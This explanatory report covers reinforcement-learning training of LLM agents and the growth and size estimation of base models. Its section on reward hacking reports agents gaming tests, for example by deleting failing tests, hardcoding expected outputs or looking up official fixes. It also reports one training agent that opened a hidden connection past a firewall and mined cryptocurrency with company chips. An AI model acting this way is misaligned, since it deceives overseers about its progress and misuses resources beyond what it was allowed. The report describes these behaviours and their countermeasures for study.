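where w is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. With ε at 0.2, a typical setting, a token from a successful rollout earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. GRPO took this limit from an older algorithm, PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, according to Zhang and colleagues, so doing without it saves a lot of memory.

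### Scripts and trained skills

A developer can also build an agent without any of this training, by scripting a pipeline. Sang and colleagues write this as a = f(π_θ), where the hand-written function f determines what happens to the model's output. In a trained agent, only the harness remains of f, and the model makes the decisions. By their account, Google's first Deep Research agent used a carefully engineered pipeline to manage its searches, while OpenAI trained a version of o3 to run the whole investigation. A script is easier to inspect and change, but it works poorly in situations its writer did not foresee.

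Training might only make a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. To test this, researchers let models make K attempts at each task and measure how often at least one succeeds. If training only improved consistency, the original model should catch up as K grows. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained models stayed ahead as K increased. The result held for three training algorithms, GRPO, PPO and GiGPO, and for tasks ranging from a simple grid game to programming over several turns. This suggests that training does more than improve consistency, though the evidence comes from small models, most with 4 or 8 billion parameters.

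### Errors that compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). A chatbot that got one answer in a hundred wrong would seem very reliable. At 99.9% per step, the agent would complete the 100-step job 90% of the time. To have a 50% chance of completing a 1,000-step job, it would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time.

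This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Both assumptions are often wrong. The agent in the sales example saw a test fail after its first repair and made a second one. Alibaba's team examined ROME's failed rollouts on hard tasks and found that the outcome usually depended on a few "crucial forks", such as whether the agent chose the right tool or read an important result correctly. But a few hard decisions can do as much damage as many easy ones. An agent that faces five hard decisions and gets each right 80% of the time will finish about 33% of its jobs.

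Frequent failure also leaves the model with little to learn from. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success, and it will learn nothing from them under GRPO. Alibaba's team responded by starting some attempts partway through a successful rollout, which either a stronger model or ROME itself had produced. In one version of the method, the model begins near the end, where it has fewer chances to fail, and the starting point moves back as it improves. On one hard task, ordinary training produced only failures, but with this method the model learned to solve the task from the beginning. The method requires that a person or model has already solved the task.

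Imitation can also teach a model mistakes. A recorded rollout may include a mistyped command or a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and a model trained on the whole record will learn to repeat them. The team therefore excluded any turn that caused an error from the training calculation during the imitation stage.

### Credit for a late reward

Suppose an agent takes 40 good steps and then deletes the wrong file. The tests fail, and the reward is zero. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, as Cui and colleagues explain, so it discourages the 40 good steps as much as the deletion. It also encourages any pointless steps in an attempt that succeeds. Over enough attempts these errors should tend to cancel out, but long attempts take a lot of compute, so the model may not get enough of them.

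One remedy is to reward progress along the way, such as by giving partial credit for each test that passes. That gives the model more to learn from but also more ways to collect rewards without finishing the task. Another is to use PPO's critic, which can estimate at each point how well the attempt is going but requires a second large network. Zhang and colleagues call assigning credit in long tasks "largely unsolved".

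Alibaba's team divided each rollout into chunks, each usually ending when the agent calls a tool. It gave every token in a chunk the same credit, and discounted the final reward by the number of chunks between that chunk and the end. Counting chunks instead of tokens makes discounting practical. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 chunks away keeps 61% of its value. If those chunks contained 5,000 tokens, discounting per token would reduce the reward to almost nothing.

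In the team's tests on a small set of tasks, this made training more stable and the finished agent more successful. But the discount gives more credit to later actions, and the most important decision may come early. An agent that chooses the wrong programming library in its second step may spend the other 48 steps competently carrying out a plan that can't succeed. Starting attempts at different points in a successful rollout partly compensates, because it gives the model extra practice at early decisions too.

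### Slow rollouts and stale data

Rollouts take most of the time in this kind of training. *PEARL* (2026) reports that they took 81.8% of the running time in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench repair tasks, even though the researchers had given rollouts four times as many chips as training. The sandboxes also add delays. Alibaba's team cites earlier work in which interaction with the environment took more than 15% of total training time. Larger models also need more computation for rollouts, because every token has to pass through the model.

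Rollouts also vary enormously in length. In the simplest arrangement, synchronous training, the whole batch has to finish before the weights change. Suppose 64 rollouts each occupy an equal share of the chips, and 63 take five minutes while one takes 40. The chips are then busy only 14% of the time. Discarding the slow rollout would avoid the wait, but *DORA* (2026) argues that the longest attempts are some of the most valuable to learn from. Extra chips do not help much, because memory speed, not calculation speed, limits how fast a model can extend a single long text.

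Many recent systems therefore use asynchronous training, in which some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. Zhipu made this change between GLM-4.5 and *GLM-5* so that its model could keep learning from long tasks. The drawback is that rollouts are stale by the time they reach the trainer, because an older version of the model wrote them and the current version might have acted differently.

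A single rollout can contain the work of several versions of the model. The training system in *MOLT* (2026) pauses unfinished rollouts, loads the new weights and resumes the rollouts where they stopped. It records the probability of each token when the model chose it, so that the trainer can later correct for the difference between versions. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay into two parts. If an agent starts a task under version 14 and finishes under version 18, and the trainer uses the result at version 20, four versions of lag built up during the work and two while the finished rollout waited in a queue. The lag during the work can look worse than it is, because the newer model may still assign about the same probability to the early steps.

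Developers differ in how much stale data they discard. Alibaba's ROLL discards any rollout that began too many model versions ago. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that ignores only the stale tokens and trains on the rest of the rollout. Solar Open 2's developers also generate several batches' worth of rollouts before the first update, because short tasks finish first and would otherwise make up almost all of the early training data.

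GRPO fits this arrangement awkwardly because it can't calculate an advantage until the whole group has finished, so one slow attempt holds up the other seven. For that reason, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces group comparisons with learning from individual rollouts.

Slightly stale data may do no harm. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on maze problems with data about 3.3 updates old. The model levelled off at about the same performance as one trained with a comparison system. But the experiment ran for only 30 rounds on mazes, so it is weak evidence about agents that work for hours on a large program.

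Asynchronous training with separate pools of chips also needs more chips overall, possibly more than a small team can afford, according to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026). *Agent Lightning* instead alternates the same chips between rollouts and updates, without waiting for the slowest attempt. ROLL similarly uses every chip for rollouts at first, then switches some to training once only the slowest attempts remain.

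Stale data causes one mismatch, and software causes another. Developers usually generate rollouts with software tuned for speed and train with different software. Even with identical weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These small discrepancies can destabilise a long training run, so Alibaba's team excluded chunks where the gap exceeded a set limit.

### The supply of environments

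Chatbot developers can collect more prompts fairly cheaply, but an agent needs a working environment, or sandbox, for each task. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, reports that Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes to train its Kimi K3 model as an agent. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that runs tens of thousands at once. These figures don't show how many different tasks there were, because a laboratory can use thousands of sandboxes for attempts at a single task.

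Good tasks are much scarcer. Alibaba's team had about 60,000 candidate tasks for ROME's reinforcement learning and kept about 2,000. It had ROME and several other open models attempt each task to estimate its difficulty, and kept the moderately hard ones. It also removed tasks whose tests did not match their descriptions, and tasks that depended on outside websites, which might limit or block the agent's visits. If a site fails during a task, the agent may go unrewarded even when it acted correctly. The team found that unreliable environments were the main source of harmful rollouts and could cause the model's performance to collapse.

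Laboratories have to keep finding tasks of the right difficulty. Once a model solves a task every time, all its attempts get the same reward, so training on that task with GRPO no longer improves the model. The laboratory then needs harder tasks, which usually take longer to build, run and check.

Variety matters as well as quantity. Kuaishou trained separate specialists for repairing software, building websites, using a command line, searching the web and general tasks, then combined them into one model. Moonshot used both real and synthetic environments for *Kimi K2*. Alibaba built an imitation online shop from real product catalogues, along with simulated file systems and billing systems, and had language models play some of the users. A simulated shop is cheap and never goes offline, but its users may be more predictable than real ones.

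Environments in which a model operates a computer through its screen are particularly hard to keep consistent. Sang and colleagues note that the same web page can change between visits or open an unexpected pop-up window. A rollout that succeeded yesterday may therefore fail today. Coding tasks have less of this problem because developers can freeze a copy of the program and everything it depends on.

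### Lin Junyang's view

Lin Junyang, who spoke at the Beijing conference in January as technical lead of Qwen, left Alibaba in early March 2026. On 26 March he published an essay about what he had learned there, according to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. In *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, Lin argues that laboratories are moving from training models to training agents, and that the quality of the environment will matter as much for agents as the diversity of examples did for earlier models.

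Lin says that in early 2025 his team wanted one model that could either answer immediately or think first, and ideally decide how much thinking each question needed. Qwen3 offered both modes in one model, but combining them well was hard, and Lin admits that the team "did not get everything right".

The main problem was the training data. Businesses that used the quick mode to rewrite text or label records in bulk wanted short, cheap answers in a fixed format, while the thinking mode needed to use more tokens on hard problems and explore several approaches. Lin says that when developers mix examples of the two carelessly, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the quick answers become less reliable and more expensive. Later in 2025, Qwen released separate models for the two modes.

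Lin acknowledges that other companies combined the modes, as Anthropic did in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Zhipu in GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek in V3.1. Qwen's experience shows that putting the modes in one model is easier than making them work well together, but not that they have to be separate. Agents face a version of the same problem at every step, when they must decide whether to keep thinking or act.

Lin expects "agentic thinking", meaning thinking in order to act, to replace much of the long, isolated reasoning of models like o1. A model that is unsure whether a program works can run it instead of reasoning about it further. He thinks this should apply even to very difficult mathematics. He also observes that building environments is becoming a business in its own right.

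The essay contains no measurements. TMTPost remarked that its ideas were not especially new and wondered whether they hinted at its author's next company or research project. But his emphasis on environments matches the experience of his former colleagues at Alibaba, who threw away most of their candidate tasks.

### Earning the reward without doing the job

Lin calls reward hacking the hardest challenge in training agents. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because reinforcement learning makes the actions that preceded a reward more likely, and the verifier can reward only what it measures. If an agent tries many approaches and one passes the tests without solving the problem, training will strengthen that approach just as it would a real solution.

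Tools give a model more ways to raise its score without doing the task. A chatbot can raise its score with flattery or a long, confident answer, but it can't tamper with the system that scores it. The agent in the sales example could have deleted the two failing tests, or written a program that printed the expected totals without reading the sales file. Lin adds that an agent with a search engine may look up the answer, and that a coding agent may find the official fix in a later version of the same program. In each case the training scores would go up, and the developers might believe that the model had become better at the work.

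Alibaba's team kept the test files out of the sandbox until the agent had finished, so the agent could not read or edit them, and used a reviewing agent to look for loopholes in each task. Even so, the team found that a significant share of the expert demonstrations it had collected for the model to imitate passed their tests but contained errors. A model can therefore learn to satisfy a weak test before reinforcement learning begins.

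One morning Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The team at first suspected a break-in or a faulty security setting, but found from its records that the agent was responsible. In one case the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, which could have let someone past the firewall. It had also used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. None of its tasks called for either. The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but doesn't show that the mining or the connection earned any reward, so this may not have been reward hacking. Either way, it was a reason to restrict each sandbox's network access. The team later created training examples in which agents avoid such actions.

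### Dependence on one harness

A model learns to act through a particular harness, which has its own tools, instructions and ways of shortening a long record. If customers use a different harness, some of what the model learned may no longer apply. Alibaba's team warns that an agent can perform much worse when the finished product manages the record differently from the training system.

During training, the team runs the product's real harness inside the sandbox. The harness sends its requests as usual, and a small program intercepts them and passes them to the model being trained. This way, developers don't have to build a copy of the harness into the training system and update it whenever the product changes. The method works with several harnesses, so developers can also vary them. Kuaishou likewise made performance across different harnesses one of the aims of KAT-Coder-V2's reinforcement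 learning.

A model can also learn to work with a system that manages its record of earlier steps. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* reports that a simple research agent could easily fill its context within 10 rounds of searching and reading. Moonshot added a way to keep important information and discard unneeded documents, which extended a single rollout to more than 50 rounds. In an early experiment, a model trained with this feature used 30% more rounds and performed better than one trained without it.

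The harness also complicates comparisons between models. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* compares the model's score in the company's own harness, Kimi Code, with rivals' scores taken mostly from the official leaderboard. Kimi K3 scored 67.3 on that leaderboard with a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard is probably a better guide for a buyer who plans to use a harness other than Kimi Code.

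### Where agents are easier to train

Training a coding agent is easier than training a chatbot in one respect, because tests can check the agent's work. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT often disagreed, and the reward model reproduced their judgments imperfectly. A good set of tests produces the same result every time and takes little compute to run. Lin considers rewards from code and mathematics much stronger than those based on general preferences, because they can be used to train models to give correct answers rather than merely plausible ones.

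Programmers have also produced an enormous amount of material that can be used for training. A bug report on GitHub may come with the original program, the accepted fix and tests that the original fails and the fix passes. No comparable archive has correct answers to questions like "How should I tell my brother I'm not coming to his wedding?" To improve a model's answers to such questions, a laboratory still has to ask people to judge them or train another model to predict those judgments.

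The advantage shrinks when agents work on tasks other than programming. Sang and colleagues point out that a good research report needs insight and critical analysis, which no simple program can check. Rewarding only the final result may encourage an agent to make things up, if it sometimes reaches the right conclusion from a false source. Training an agent to write market reports therefore involves both the slow rollouts of a coding agent and the uncertain scoring of a chatbot, which probably helps explain why coding agents became useful first.

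## How large have base models become, and why did they first stop growing?

The laboratories say they now build on much larger base models, but they leave out a pause in that growth. Base models grew very quickly until GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For the next two years, many of the best models used only slightly more computation than GPT-4, and some were probably smaller. Growth resumed in 2026. This growth is easy to document for companies that publish their models' sizes, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't, and outside estimates for their models can differ by a factor of five or more.

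### Growth up to GPT-4

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4, but the computation used to train it can be roughly estimated. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the training run took about 2 × 10^25 operations.

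Up to GPT-4, each whole-number GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Compute for the largest training runs was still growing about fivefold a year, which would compound to a factor of 56 over the same period, but those runs often didn't produce the best models. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its competitors.

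Some leading models may even have shrunk. GPT-4o replaced GPT-4 as OpenAI's main chat model in 2024. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested both models on the same questions about obscure facts, and GPT-4 scored 68.6% to GPT-4o's 65.4%. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 would be about 1.6 times the size of GPT-4o. That difference is well within the method's margin of error, so it is only weak evidence that GPT-4o is smaller.

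### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI went back to a much larger model with GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Many people found it disappointing, especially compared with smaller models that were better at programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for OpenAI.

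Six months later OpenAI released GPT-5, which was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first such drop from one GPT to the next.

Epoch AI argues that base models first stopped growing because, with the reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pretraining, and it cost far less. Before reasoning models, laboratories typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If a laboratory spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on post-training it, tripling the pretraining would cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million.

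A laboratory could also use the new methods to save money. Epoch AI estimates that they let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth as much pretraining, but warns that this figure comes from limited data and depends on the benchmark. In the example, it would reduce the cost of pretraining to $20 million and the total from $202 million to $22 million.

This shows how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but giving GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training might have produced an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI couldn't do that in time. Developers have to run many experiments to find a post-training method that works, and each experiment takes longer and costs more on a larger model, partly because of the rollouts. They also have to design good tasks, which takes time. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding, and some people had been expecting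 a GPT-5 since November 2023. In Epoch AI's account, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have saved money by training a small model to imitate a large one.

The explanation fits what OpenAI released, but it is an outsider's reconstruction, and its dollar figures are illustrative. It also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, counting experiments.

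Transformer adds a shortage of chips to the explanation. Another hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would have required about 10^27 operations. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and such a run would occupy at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months. By one estimate, 44% of OpenAI's compute went to answering users. That left the equivalent of 280,000 chips for everything else, and the run would have taken more than 70% of them.

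The shortage explains why GPT-5 was not a hundred times larger than GPT-4, but not why it used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had already trained. Epoch AI's argument about post-training is a more convincing explanation for the drop in compute. The two accounts are not independent, since Transformer relied heavily on Epoch AI's work.

xAI's Grok 4 is some evidence that OpenAI made a reasonable choice. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, and Epoch AI puts the cost of training at around $500 million. Yet it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result", while other companies put more effort into better algorithms.

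### The memory needed to serve a large model

After training a model, a company has to serve it, meaning run it for customers. In 2025 much of the available hardware was poorly suited to serving models with several trillion parameters. The hardware has to keep all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters in fast memory, not just the active ones.

Nvidia's standard servers joined eight chips through very fast connections and had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of combined memory, depending on the chip. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes. Compressing the parameters to half a byte each would still leave 1.5 terabytes, slightly more than the largest of these servers could hold. The memory also has to hold the text the model is processing, and an agent's long record can take up a lot of space.

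A company can spread the model over several servers, but data moves between them more slowly than within one. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 system avoids much of this delay by joining 72 chips that together have 14 terabytes of memory. Nvidia began selling these systems in 2024, but data centres did not have enough of them to serve a flagship model to hundreds of millions of people until well into 2026. Google's Trillium systems already had about 8 terabytes, and Amazon's Trainium 2 Ultra had 6. Google and Anthropic, which uses Google's and Amazon's chips, may therefore have been able to offer larger models earlier than OpenAI, which relied on Nvidia.

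Good engineering can get around the small memory of each server. DeepSeek served its V3 model, which dates from December 2024 and has 671 billion parameters, on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 ordinary servers, each group with about 25 terabytes of memory in total. The memory limit probably still made very large models slower and more expensive to offer, and gave companies another reason to prefer smaller ones.

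The number of connected chips still matters for the models of 2026. Moonshot AI stores the weights of its Kimi K3 model in a four-bit format, so its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes. Even so, it recommends running the model on systems with 64 or more connected chips, because larger groups are more efficient.

### Growth in 2026

Developers who publish their models' sizes have reported rapid growth since mid-2025.

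| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | December 2025 | about 0.3 trillion | — | — |
| MiMo-V2-Pro (Xiaomi) | March 2026 | over 1 trillion | 42 billion | 27 trillion for its successor, V2.5-Pro |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | by April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | — | — |
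| MAI-Base-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 30 trillion |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | — |
| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | — |

*Kimi K2* reports the token count for Kimi K2, and Microsoft AI (2026) reports the figures for MAI-Base-1 in its paper on MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model built on that base. Microsoft used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to remove any that its sources contained.

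Xiaomi, Moonshot and Microsoft each made their models about three times larger within about a year. They kept the share of parameters used for each token at around 3% or 4%, so the computation per token grew too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as Kimi K2.

Xiaomi and Microsoft, with its first base model, were catching up to the size of existing models. Kimi K3 and MAI-Base-2 were much larger than any earlier model in the table. Moonshot AI says it had the largest open model for nine of the twelve months before K3's release. The other three months roughly match the time between the releases of DeepSeek V4 Pro and K3.

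According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot's researchers wanted a larger model because open models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters while reinforcement learning became more sophisticated. They said developers who kept applying better methods to a base of the same size would eventually reach a limit. OpenAI was in the opposite position in 2025, when it could improve its models with less compute through better post-training. Epoch AI had expected that advantage to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, laboratories could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1% of pretraining, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and tripling it would then take far more compute than before.

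K3 is a poor test of the argument about a ceiling, because Moonshot AI changed much more than the model's size. Moonshot says a new network design and better training methods and data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into performance. In Moonshot's tests, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models.

A model's total parameter count can also overstate the compute used to train it. By the rule from the first section, training Kimi K2 took 6 × 32 billion active parameters × 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training about three years earlier. MAI-Base-1 took about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of GPT-4's compute. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, the training took about as much compute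 as GPT-4's. A laboratory can therefore have a much larger network than it had in 2024 without a correspondingly large training run, and the growth in the table is weak evidence of the size of the largest runs at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Anthropic has not said how many parameters its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models have, and OpenAI has not given figures for GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. OpenAI is rumoured to have trained a model with 10 trillion parameters, but it has not confirmed this.

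Outsiders can estimate a closed model's size from its price and speed, using assumptions about the hardware. The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because they don't know which chips a company uses, how many requests it processes together or how much profit it makes. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tried to avoid these assumptions by measuring how many obscure facts a model knows.

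A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it can recall the year National Pingtung University of Education opened only if its weights store that fact. Earlier research found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Picking one year from about 500 plausible ones takes around 9 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter a founding year uses the capacity of four or five parameters. A model that stores more of these facts should therefore need more parameters, however well it reasons.

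Li wrote 1,400 questions, with help from GPT-5 for the easier ones, and divided them into seven levels of obscurity. The easiest include the capital of Portugal. Many of the hardest ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist and one piece of that person's work. Li then tested open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million parameters to the 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and fitted a line:

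$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

Here A is the model's score, averaged over the seven levels, and N is its total number of parameters in billions. The values of α and β come from the open models. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for N:

$$\hat{N} = 10^{(A-\beta)/\alpha}$$

In the current version of the paper, α is 0.159, which means that a model ten times larger scores about 16 percentage points higher. The size estimate is therefore very sensitive to small differences in score, and five extra percentage points double it.

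The first version, published in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.6 about 5.3 trillion. These estimates spread quickly on social media. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two serious problems.

The first was in the scoring. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and admitting ignorance scored zero. Suppose a small model answers 20 of the 200 questions at one level correctly, gets 100 wrong and admits ignorance on the rest. Its score for that level should be −0.4. The paper said such negative scores were kept, but the code changed them to zero.

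This mostly helped small models, because they guess more. Benjamin and Lawrence found that without the change, scores dropped from about 0.05 to −0.39 for models with under a billion parameters, but only from 0.57 to 0.51 for those with over 500 billion. By raising the small models' scores, the code made the fitted line too flat. Size then appears to have less effect on the score, so a model with a very high score appears enormous.

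The second problem was ambiguous or wrongly marked questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131, about 9% of the total, most of them hard. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only answer marked correct was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson. About a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two well-cited people.

Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence don't consider this figure reliable either. They present it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to the analyst's choices.

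Li agreed in a reply under the post. He said he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The estimates he listed ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, depending on the scoring rule and the set of open models used.

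Li originally chose the settings that best fit the open models. Benjamin and Lawrence found that a smaller penalty for wrong answers fit those models even better but gave estimates for closed models that looked too low. The choice of settings matters much more for GPT-5.5 than for the open models because GPT-5.5 scores higher than any of them, so estimating its size requires extending the fitted line beyond the data.

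Li has since revised the paper. The new version removes the penalty for wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives ranges that should contain the true size 90% of the time. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters (range 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion (range 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The range for GPT-5.5 is so wide that it includes both the original estimate of 9.7 trillion and, at its lower end, the corrected one of 1.5 trillion. Even this range may be too narrow, because only two of the open models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters.

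Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro provides a small test of Li's method. Li treated it as a closed model and estimated 1.4 trillion parameters. Xiaomi reports 1.02 trillion, so the estimate was about 40% too high, which is a good result for this method. The worst errors among the open models were much larger. Li's line gives 18 billion parameters for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion.

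Removing the penalty also means that guessing no longer lowers a model's score, while caution can lower it a lot. Without long reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 is estimated at about 1.3 trillion parameters and the later Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the drop to the newer model declining to answer far more often, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

The general relationship between size and factual knowledge has held up better. Benjamin and Lawrence found it in every group of open models they examined. They also confirmed that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge better than active parameters do, and that newer open models don't know more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Knowledge of obscure facts is therefore a better guide to growth than tests of reasoning and programming, on which newer models do much better at any given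 size and a high score may have nothing to do with a larger base.

### The forecast about GPT-6

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the gains that reasoning training offers for little compute to run out within about a year, just as OpenAI's new data centres opened. It also warned that shortages of good pretraining data or training environments could prevent the increase. Josh You made a more specific prediction to Transformer, that nobody would complete a 10^27-operation pretraining run until 2027.

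OpenAI has since released GPT-6 without saying how much compute it used, so the first prediction remains unconfirmed. Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI returned to larger base models, possibly before GPT-6. On Li's test, GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. The difference corresponds to a model more than four times as large. Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of the method's problems, though a change in how readily the model guesses could explain part of the gap.

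OpenAI's own figures also show that base models have improved. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to below 0.8 for its newest models. It has therefore fallen more since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But better data and algorithms also reduce perplexity, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from size.

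Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, for example, has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on the same test set, which Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described as "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. In October he had told employees that Microsoft's model was better than OpenAI's and had used a quarter of the training compute, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider's. Suleyman said the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft has about OpenAI's models. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI but is trying to depend on it less, so he had a reason to make Microsoft's model look good.

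Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, that took about 4 × 10^25 operations. If the claim about compute is right, OpenAI's model used four times as much, so a rough estimate is nearly 2 × 10^26 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^26 if Microsoft used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

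Outside estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are around 3 × 10^26 operations. The base model behind GPT-5.6 therefore probably used a similar amount, well under 10^27 operations, which is consistent with You's prediction. If GPT-6 has the same base model, whether Epoch AI was right may depend on how much compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning.

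## Why is a very large base model harder to build?

A very large base model, such as Microsoft's MAI-Base-2, takes so much computation that a laboratory can rarely train it twice. The laboratory has to settle the design using much smaller models, then keep thousands of chips working together for weeks.

### The cost of one run

According to *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (October 2026), Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2 on 50 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

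6 × 80 billion active parameters × 50 trillion tokens ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations

That comes to about 4.6 × 10^14 operations a second for each of the 16,000 GB200 chips over the run's 38 days. Nvidia rates the chip at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. Microsoft therefore got about 18% of the rated speed if it trained mostly in 16-bit, and about 9% if it trained mostly in 8-bit.

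Other teams report higher figures on Nvidia's older H100 chips. *Dion3* (2026) gives 40% as typical for mixture-of-experts models of Kimi K2's size. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and search, reports about 60% of the chips' 16-bit rating. But ZGCM-1's developers trained in 8-bit arithmetic, and they reached only about 30% of the 8-bit rating.

Microsoft's chips were probably busier than 18% suggests. The rule of thumb leaves out some of the computation for long texts and any intermediate results that the chips calculated twice to save memory. The 38 days may also include time lost to breakdowns. Even so, the earlier estimate of about 4 × 10^25 operations, which assumed that the chips ran at a third of their 16-bit rating, now looks too high. If OpenAI's base model took four times as much compute as Microsoft's, it took about 10^26 operations, a third of the outside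 estimates for GPT-4.5.

The run used 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $44 million at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Microsoft could afford several such runs, but ten attempts would have occupied all 16,000 chips for more than a year.

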